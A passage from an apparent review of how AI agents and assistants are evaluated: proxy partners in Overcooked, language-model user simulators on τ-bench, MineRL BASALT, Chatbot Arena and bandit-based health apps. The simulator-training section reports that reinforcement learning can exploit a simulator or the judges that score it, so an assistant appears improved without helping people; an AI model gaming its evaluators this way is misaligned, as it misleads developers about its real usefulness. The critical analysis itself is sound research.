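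### Do proxies rank agents as people do?

A proxy could differ from people in many ways and still rank agents correctly, which is what most researchers need from it. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared proxies with people directly and proposed a way to generate test partners without human recordings.

Their method gives each partner its own preferences. The partner's reward is the normal game reward plus a bonus or penalty for up to three kinds of event. For example, a partner that gets 10 points for picking up an onion and loses 20 for delivering a soup should learn to fetch ingredients and leave the deliveries to the other cook. For each partner, the researchers also train a best response, an agent that learns to play with that particular partner. They then choose 20 or 30 partners whose best responses differ as much as possible, since two partners that call for the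 same behaviour test the same skill. The final score is the agent's return divided by the best response's return with the same partner. If the best response earns 80 points and the agent earns 60, the score is 0.75, so a weak partner doesn't automatically lower the agent's score.

To check the method, Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected usable data from 145 people, who each played with seven agents in two kitchens. The published comparison covers five of the agents. The table shows how well each kind of test partner reproduced the ranking from people, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

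| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the methods MEP and HSP ranked first and third with the proxies, but their positions were reversed with people. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.60, and a random order of five agents would agree with people at least this well about one time in six. Much of the agreement came from the easy case of ordinary self-play, which was last in every ranking. Without self-play, the correlation falls to 0.20.

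The ZSC-Eval partners did better, but two rankings of five agents are not much evidence. HSP also trains with partners that have preferences of this kind, which could give it an advantage in the test. Another weakness is that a designer has to choose the events by guessing in advance which habits matter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their partners may not fully represent real ones.

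Results from other Overcooked studies are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues' CECP agent ranked first with both proxies and people. Chaudhary and colleagues' method clearly beat four others when paired with a proxy in two kitchens. With 40 people, it beat the previous best method by 38% in one kitchen, but the two methods did not differ significantly in the other. Proxy tests correctly picked out a strong method in both studies, but in one kitchen they showed a clear winner where tests with people did not.

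A direct test of the Hanabi rankings would not need an unusually large study. Attig and colleagues had 94 people play six games of Hanabi each, two with another person and two with each of two artificial agents. The same design with two agents from the challenge would give 188 games per agent. That is far fewer than the 1,000 in an official entry, but each agent would play with 94 different partners instead of two.

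## Can language models replace the users of an assistant?

A user simulator is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the user in a conversation with an assistant. Researchers can use it to test an assistant in thousands of conversations before release, or to train the assistant on those conversations. In two comparisons from 2026, simulated customers were more polite than real people, and tests with them often gave the wrong success rate. In trials, people preferred some assistants trained with simulators to the untrained versions, but in one case they showed no clear preference.

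### Simulators before language models

Researchers who built spoken booking systems had the same shortage of users. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) mentions a system with about 10⁸⁷ possible states, while collections of recorded dialogues typically held about a thousand conversations. They therefore fitted a statistical model of the user to the recordings and trained the system by having it interact with that model. Most of these models produced intentions, such as "give destination: London", rather than whole sentences.

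The simplest user simulator, the bigram model, chose the user's next action from the system's last action alone, so a simulated traveller could ask to fly from New York to New York. Later simulators kept a fixed goal throughout, either by following a hand-drawn map of every possible path through the conversation or by making each answer depend on the user's goal and memory.

Whether a policy looked good could depend on the choice of simulator. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained flight-booking policies with three simulators. A policy earned 25 points for obtaining each of four travel details and 25 for confirming it, and lost a point for every action. The policy trained with the bigram simulator scored 129.9 when tested with that simulator, above the 108.2 that the best handwritten system had scored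 with people. When tested with a better simulator, the same policy scored 62.9. Policies trained with the better simulators also did well with the bigram simulator.

Language models let simulated users say things that earlier simulators could not. But Balog and Zhai point out that it is hard to give these models human limits, such as being unable to reason through every option.

### How τ-bench works

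*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test in which a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent can look up and change records with software tools, and it must follow a written company policy. The customer has instructions that the agent can't see.

In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The right outcome is to return the bottle, refund her credit card and tell her the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

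After the conversation, a program computes

reward = r_action × r_output.

The value of r_action is 1 if the final database exactly matches the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Otherwise each is 0. An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions 41.64 therefore gets a reward of 0. The wording of the conversation doesn't matter, which makes the check fast and objective. But an agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm breaks the policy and still gets a reward of 1, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

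Yao and colleagues also measure reliability by having the simulator play the same customer several times. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimated chance that *k* attempts would all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. An agent that succeeds six times out of eight has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 21%. In the original tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

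A later version, τ²-bench, includes technical-support tasks in which the customer can operate tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes.

### The same tasks with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated all 165 tasks with people as the customers. They recruited 451 people in the United States and collected 495 conversations, three per task. Participants played the customer described in the instructions, talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2, and then rated it. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

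The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Its success rate with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour was lower than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the complicated instructions.

One retail task shows why simulated customers can be easier to serve than real ones. A person who wanted to return an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode, had to try again with a user ID, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, gave its details clearly and finished in three turns.

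#### The similarity index

Zhou and colleagues combined several such differences into an index from 0 to 100:

index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)] / 6.

D1 to D4 cover communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, expressions of doubt and requests for clarification, and reactions such as frustration or a change of approach. ECE is the calibration error, which compares success rates. MAE is the average difference between human and language model ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

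Each of D1 to D4 is an average of several Dice scores. If a behaviour has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its Dice score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

People wrote turns of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 1.0% of the time. The score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 6.7. The table applies the same formula to three other behaviours:

| Share of customer turns | People | GPT-4o | Dice score |
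|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| Polite expressions | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

The score depends only on the ratio of the two values, so 1% and 2% give the same score as 40% and 80%. A rare behaviour can therefore lower the index as much as one that affects every conversation.

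The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Zhou and colleagues got a score of 92.7 when they compared the three groups of people with each other. Stronger models were not reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than the small model GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. The newest of the 31 models date from early 2026, so the ranking is already old.

#### The calibration error

To compute a simulator's calibration error, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, based on the agent's average success rate across all the simulators. For each group, they calculated the absolute difference between the agent's success rate with that simulator and its success rate with people. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more tasks.

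Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of 100 easy tasks with simulated customers and 80% with people. In 65 hard tasks, it succeeds 30% of the time with simulated customers and 45% with people. Both overall success rates are about 66%, but the calibration error is (100 × 0.10 + 65 × 0.15) / 165, or 0.12, because the simulator overestimates the agent's success with people on easy tasks and underestimates it on hard ones.

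Different groups of people had a calibration error of 0.081 when compared with each other, which is roughly what chance would produce with 165 conversations per group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same error, even though its index was only 60.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index but an error of 0.119. For a researcher who only wants to predict success rates, the calibration error is therefore more useful than the index, because it makes up only one sixth of the index score.

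#### What people thought of the results

People often disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They also rated the agent's efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance nearly the same in both groups.

This doesn't show that people were always right, because a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record or broke a company rule. The check can also be wrong, since it rejects a second acceptable solution to some tasks. People could choose a separate answer for requests that the agent had refused because of company policy. The check gave 81% of these requests a score of 1, which is reasonable if the refusal was correct, but the score doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from a completed request.

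Asking a language model to rate the agent did not solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than the participants did, on a scale with a range of only 2. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion.

#### Limits of the comparison

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants had not played their role or answered the survey properly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject confused or uncooperative customers, the remaining conversations would make people seem more like simulators than they are.

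The participants were also acting. Someone about to lose a real refund may be more persistent than someone following a script, or may give up on the software and ask for a manager. The study can't show how much real customers differ from its participants.

### Other countries and dialects

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o on 18 of the retail tasks, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as users. Each participant completed four tasks, and most of the nine groups had about 40 people. The instructions left out names and personality traits, and participants could otherwise talk as they normally would.

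Before the human study, the researchers tested the same agent with four simulated customers on all 115 retail tasks. Its success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If two agents are tested with different simulators, a nine-point difference between their scores could therefore come entirely from the simulators.

On the 18 selected tasks, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of runs with simulated customers and 45.2% of conversations with Americans. These averages are fairly close, but the gap between simulation and people varied with task difficulty. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

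Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably a statistical effect. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs and used those same runs as the simulated success rate. All five runs of a task may fail through bad luck, and the task may then do better when tested again with the same simulator. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would later succeed about 14% of the time, and tasks with three successes about 57% of the time. Luck could therefore explain almost half of the gap on the hardest tasks, but very little of the gap on the moderate ones.

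#### Who the simulator represents

Among Americans, the match was worse for Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English than for White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the Black participants and 50.6% with the White participants, and the calibration errors were 20.3 and 11.7 percentage points, respectively. Among those aged 55 or older, the agent succeeded 33.4% of the time with the Black participants, of whom there were only 22, and 52.1% with the White participants.

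These groups differed in both race and dialect, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

Among 18- to 34-year-olds in the other three countries, success rates ranged from 43.5% in Kenya to 46.2% in India. The differences between countries were not significant, but calibration error was higher in all three than for Standard American English speakers of the same age. Benchmark designers who validate a simulator with only one group may not notice that it represents others badly.

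#### Where the studies agree

Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite. In Seshadri and colleagues' conversations, simulated customers used a polite expression in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. Zhou and colleagues found a higher success rate with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Seshadri and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o, the only simulator they compared with people, but the gap was much smaller, and it reversed on the hardest tasks.

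The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the failures with people. People more often misunderstood their task or left part of it out. A developer who studies only simulated failures may work on the agent's tool use when the real problem is that the agent doesn't notice what the customer has forgotten.

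Better instructions only partly helped. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, these instructions made the model less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt far too often. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to limit polite expressions, which lowered the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants, but the same approach increased it for Kenyans.

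Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether a benchmark with simulated customers ranks competing agents correctly, which is its main purpose.

### Training an assistant with a simulator

A simulator's faults matter more when researchers also use it to train the assistant. Reinforcement learning finds whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour that works only with this simulated user. If researchers then test the assistant with the same simulator, the assistant will appear to have improved, as the flight-booking policy did with the bigram model.

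#### CollabLLM

Training of this kind can still help people. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted an assistant that would ask useful questions before starting work. Ordinary training rewards each reply separately, so a complete but misguided draft may score better than a question. CollabLLM instead scores a reply by what is likely to happen after it:

1. The assistant writes a possible reply.
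2. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, continues the conversation with the assistant for a few turns. The software repeats this to get several possible futures.
3. Each future receives a score for how well it meets the user's goal and how engaging it is, minus a penalty for length.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply.

In an invented example, an immediate draft leads to three futures with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, while a question about the intended audience leads to scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The rewards are 0.4 for the draft and 0.7 for the question, so the assistant learns to ask.

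Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The third assistant was the original model with instructions to ask questions. People spent more time with it than with CollabLLM, and some found it repetitive. Each conversation took about 28 minutes and cost $10, so collecting 10,000 for training would cost $100,000.

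The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that UserRL, a set of training environments with simulated users, helped a mid-sized open model outperform proprietary ones, and that tests with people confirmed the result.

#### Changing only the simulator

Neither result shows how much the choice of simulator matters. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. They kept everything else the same, including the language-model judges that provided the reward.

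One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to act as a user. The researchers made another by further training the same model on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the human trial, 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one.

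The table gives the judges' scores out of 100 in simulated conversations and, in the last row, how often people preferred the trained assistant to the original:

| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with role-played users | Trained with WildChat-based users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played users | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat-based users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Users based on later WildChat data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
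| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with role-played users gained 20 points with the simulator used to train it, but people showed no clear preference for it over the original. The 95% confidence interval for their preference is 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small benefit is still possible. The assistant trained with WildChat-based users did better with people and with every simulator, including those not used in its training.

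Testing with an unfamiliar simulator revealed much, but not all, of the problem. The assistant trained with role-played users still gained 12 points in that test. One possible reason is that the same judges apparently provided both the training reward and the test scores, so the assistant may have learned to give responses that those judges score highly.

Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant with each simulator, so a lucky training seed could explain a single win. Their other experiments make that explanation less likely. On WildBench, a benchmark built from 1,024 real conversations, five assistants trained with various role-played users beat the original assistant in 55% to 63% of comparisons, while three trained with WildChat-based users beat it in 68% to 75%. Larger WildChat-based simulators also produced better assistants, but larger role-played ones gave no significant improvement.

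CollabLLM also used a role-played user, and its assistant did help people. The two projects used different assistants, simulators and ways of computing the reward. CollabLLM's training also included document writing, the same kind of task as its human trial, whereas Suh and colleagues trained on general conversation. Role-played users can therefore be good enough for some purposes, but there is no reliable way yet to predict which.

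### Purpose-built user models

Training a simulator on real conversations does not make it suitable for every task, because it can learn how people talk to a chatbot without learning to keep track of an order number and a list of conditions. UserLM, an earlier model trained on the user side of WildChat, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index and sometimes responded as if it were the customer-service agent.

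Newer projects use reinforcement learning to train the simulator itself. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards replies that are hard to tell from a real user's. Its evaluation included 360 people, who read a user's history and guessed which of two replies was real. This test measures whether single replies look human, not whether an assistant trained on them will be more helpful.

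*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulated user rate its own satisfaction after each reply. Small assistants trained on these ratings did better on WildBench than those trained on a separate judge's scores, and training took less computing. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. In eight environments, agents trained with this simulator beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. This is good evidence that the agents did not depend on one simulator. But all nine test users were language models, which may share habits that people don't have.

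### Checking a sample of tasks with people

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating some of the tasks with people. The repeated tasks should cover every type and include both easy and hard ones. Researchers would then report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same with people.

The number of people needed depends on how close the agents' success rates are. Suppose one agent succeeds with 65% of people and another with 45%. With one conversation per person, about 93 people per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the second agent succeeds with 55%, the number rises to about 372 per agent.

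Seshadri and colleagues expected four tasks to take 35 to 40 minutes, or a little over nine minutes each. At $20 an hour, the smaller comparison would cost about $580 and the larger one about $2,300, before recruitment fees. These are modest sums for a final test of two agents, but comparing ten closely matched agents at the larger sample size would require over 3,700 conversations and cost more than $11,000.

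## Can shared contests with human judges make results comparable?

In a shared contest, many teams submit systems to one organiser, who gives every entry the same kinds of task and recruits one pool of people to judge them. This makes entries much easier to compare than results from separate user studies. But scores from different contests are not comparable, and the order of closely matched entries may be due to chance. Teams that can test many versions of a system in private also have an advantage.

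### What a contest can fix

Separate studies differ in their participants, instructions and tasks. If 25 students give one robot an average rating of 4 out of 5 and 40 online workers give another 3.5, the first robot isn't necessarily better. In a contest, these factors affect all entries alike. Each team also prepares its own entry, so nobody can win by testing a rival's method with poor settings. The Hanabi challenge has the same advantages, but it uses trained proxies instead of people.

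Judges still disagree with each other, and since teams usually submit only one trained system, a lucky training seed can still decide a contest.

### MineRL BASALT

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a contest for tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score with a program. The agents played Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world and build things from blocks. They had four tasks:

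- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen next to a village house and lead a pair of animals into it
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village

The game gave no reward for these tasks. Teams received recordings of people doing them and could use almost any training method. The organisers then ran and recorded every agent in the same set of test worlds. A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents in the same world, and decided which had done better.

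TrueSkill, a rating system for games, turned these decisions into scores. It estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. A win against a strong opponent raises the estimate more than a win against a weak one. For each task, the organisers then calculated

normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where x is the agent's rating, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the entries' ratings. An agent's final score was its average over the four tasks. The minimum divisor of 1 matters when all the agents are about equally good at a task. If σ is 0.2, an agent 0.3 above the mean scores 0.3 instead of 1.5, so a tiny difference can't decide the contest.

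#### The 2021 contest

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that ten teams entered all four tasks and that ranking them took thousands of comparisons. The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth scored 0.05. Shah and colleagues think repeating the evaluation could plausibly have changed the order of the top three.

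Their figures support this. An agent's rating on one task typically had a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks were independent, a team's average had a standard error of up to 0.35, and the difference between two teams' averages had a standard error of up to 0.5. First and third place were 0.12 apart. By this rough estimate, even the gap between third and fourth place could be due to chance.

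The contest also gave teams little help while they were developing their agents. A public leaderboard was supposed to show their progress using comparisons by participants and volunteers, but they made too few, and the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's. Shah and colleagues recommend making such a leaderboard accurate or removing it, and allowing at least three months for the final evaluation.

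#### The 2022 contest

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the next contest attracted 63 teams and 504 submissions. The organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Judges had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and explain each decision, which made careless answers easier to spot. After the organisers removed 417 poor answers, 3,049 answers from 65 judges remained.

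Judges called a draw in 28% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the task, down from 80% in 2021. The agents may have become easier to tell apart, or the new judges may have been more willing to pick a winner.

The organisers also entered two expert human players and an agent that acted at random:

| Entry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human players | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, first place | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second place | 0.13 |
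| Organisers' baseline | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.35 |

These reference points show that the winner was well ahead of the other programs but far behind people, which a ranking of the teams alone could not reveal. The scores still depend on which other agents took part, so GoUp's 0.73 doesn't mean it was better than the 2021 winner, which scored 0.67.

This kind of contest rewards results regardless of method. The organisers wanted to promote learning from human feedback, but the team GoUp combined trained networks with handwritten scripts, including fixed sequences of actions for building walls and doors. Another team, KAIROS, did train its agent on human preferences, and scored −0.36, slightly below the baseline. It received a separate research prize.

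#### Reusing the judgments

Collecting the 2022 judgments cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per comparison. To save others this expense, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released the videos and judgments for 17 agents, including the human players, in *BEDD*. Researchers with a new agent can record it in the same worlds and pay people to compare the recordings with the released videos. The 17 agents averaged about 359 comparisons each. The same number for a new agent would cost about $1,750, roughly an eighth of the cost of the full set.

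The drawback is that the new agent has different judges. If they care more about a tidy house than the 2022 judges did, part of the new agent's rating will reflect their taste. Repeating some of the old comparisons with the new judges would help detect this. The old opponents will also become less useful as agents improve, because once an agent beats all of them every time, its wins no longer show how much better it is.

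The data set also includes judges' 27,905 answers to more specific questions. They show, for example, that GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' rate but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its original procedure. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

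Visitors choose their own prompts, so the models, unlike the Minecraft agents, don't all face the same tasks. But both models in a comparison answer the same prompt, and the site chooses which models appear. With enough votes, differences in prompt difficulty should average out. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes and found good agreement between visitors and expert raters.

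#### From votes to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model, which also turns choices between clips into a reward function, gives each assistant a rating that best explains all its wins and losses. Two assistants can therefore have comparable ratings without ever meeting, if they have faced some of the same opponents. As LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* explains, the site rescales the ratings to look like those in chess. On the chess scale, the probability that A beats B is

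P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes. The first model had a rating of 1,527 and the tenth had 1,501. The difference is 26 points, so the first model's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−26/400)) = 0.537, or about 54%.

The second model had 1,520, which gives the leader only a 51% chance of beating it. Detecting such a small advantage with 80% power from direct comparisons alone would take about 19,000 votes. First place on this list is therefore weak evidence of which of the top models a particular person would prefer.

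#### Private testing

Companies can test unreleased models on the site under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million comparisons and found that some companies tested many versions at once and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models were also on the site.

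Choosing the best of several results inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. A measured rating is the true rating plus an error. The version with the highest measured rating is likely to have a large positive error, so its score will probably fall when new people vote.

The size of this effect depends on the number of votes. Suppose each version faces evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known. After 1,000 votes, the win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11. After 3,000 votes, it is about 6. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of several identical versions will be too high by these amounts on average:

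| Identical versions | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

These amounts are small compared with the difference between a good model and a bad one, but they can change the order near the top. In the November 2026 ranking, an extra 13 points would have moved the tenth model to third place.

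Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering the same model twice. It scored 1,069 under one name and 1,052 under the other, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of it is probably real.

#### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlap, so chance could explain the difference between their scores. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can hide the lower score benefits from chance differences.

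The operators have a better argument about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper gives two conflicting results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that such results depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose themselves. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. New votes also reduce the gain. If a score is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 from new visitors will bring the average error down to about 7 points.

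A company that chooses a version visitors really do prefer keeps that advantage as new votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help companies find their best model. But the ranking can mislead readers if the public gets a different model. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena's operators criticised Meta for not making clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. They then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

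#### Unequal access to data

A company that runs its own model on the site can collect the prompts that visitors send to that model. It therefore gets more training data if it enters more versions or its models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

They trained a model on different mixtures of data to find out whether such data help. When the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. The experiment is still good evidence that training on the site's data helps with the kind of questions its visitors ask.

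The operators also dispute the data shares, putting open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement seems to be about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding them to the 29.7% gives 38.6%.

#### What has changed since 2025

In May 2025, LMArena (2025) introduced a "provisional" label for models from companies that had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially retired.

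Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out the current rules, extends the label, now called "preliminary", to every model that was on the site anonymously before its release. Arena also adjusts the ratings for how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three versions at a time, but companies can still test several versions and receive the results privately. Outsiders therefore can't see how many attempts produced a published score, although new votes should gradually correct the part of that score that was due to luck.

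In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and these comparisons had other biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat had an advantage. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

### Watching a recording or using the system

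The BASALT judges watched recordings of the agents and never played with them. This makes the evaluation easier to repeat, because many judges can see the same behaviour. But recordings like these can't show how an agent responds to a person. An agent playing a cook in Overcooked might look skilled in a video and still keep getting in a human partner's way.

Chatbot Arena measures interaction, since visitors ask their own questions and can react to the answers. However, they may vote before they find out whether an answer is useful, for example by choosing the clearer of two recipes without cooking either.

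In June 2026, Arena added a ranking based on how people behave while an assistant works on longer tasks, including whether they download its files, express disapproval or ask it to try again. Such measures can also mislead. One originally recorded how often an assistant fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. As Arena explains, an assistant that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that was right the first time got no credit. Since September 2026, the score has also counted turns that needed no correction.

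## How is a system judged that keeps learning while people use it?

A trial of a fixed system tests a single policy, but a system that keeps learning may change its policy every week, so the last participants may encounter a different policy from the first participants. Digital health researchers have studied this problem most closely, because they build learning algorithms into phone apps and test the apps in clinical trials. They have good methods for estimating the effect of a single message and for checking whether an algorithm's apparent learning was due to chance. There is less evidence that learning helps people more than a simpler way of choosing messages would.

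### Thompson sampling

Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) note in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* that health apps that learn during a trial mostly use contextual bandits. A bandit has to try actions whose effects are still uncertain, but each poor choice affects a real person. Thompson sampling, a common way to balance learning against choosing well, picks actions partly at random and usually favours the better one more strongly as evidence accumulates.

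Suppose an app decides whether to send someone a prompt to brush their teeth. The *advantage* of the prompt is the expected reward with it minus the expected reward without it. This number is unknown, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over its possible values. Before each decision, it draws one value from the distribution and sends the prompt if the value is positive. The chance of sending the prompt is therefore the probability, given the data so far, that sending it is better than not sending it.

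In an invented example, the distribution is a bell curve centred on 4 extra seconds of brushing, with a standard deviation of 8. The algorithm then sends the prompt 69% of the time. After more data, the standard deviation may shrink to 3. The chance of a prompt then rises to 91% if the centre is still 4, or falls to 9% if the centre has moved to −4.

A contextual bandit needs an advantage for every situation. Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, calculated it as

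advantage = β₀ + β₁ × evening + β₂ × recent brushing + β₃ × recent prompts + β₄ × app opened yesterday.

The algorithm started with a distribution for the five β values and updated it as data came in. Results from mornings also improved its predictions for evenings, which sped up learning. But a formula this simple can't represent every pattern, such as when a prompt works only in the evening and only for people who opened the app the day before.

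### The effect of a single prompt

Thompson sampling chooses partly at random, so each decision is a small experiment, and an app may make more than a hundred such decisions for one person. Researchers can compare what people did after a prompt with what they did when they got none. This design is called a *micro-randomised trial*.

A comparison of brushing times with and without a prompt has to account for the algorithm sending prompts more often at some times than at others. In an invented example, a prompt always adds 10 seconds of brushing, and people brush for longer in the evening. The algorithm sends a prompt 80% of the time in the morning and 20% of the time in the evening.

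| Time | Decisions with a prompt | Average brushing | Decisions without a prompt | Average brushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 80 | 70 seconds | 20 | 60 seconds |
| Evening | 20 | 110 seconds | 80 | 100 seconds |

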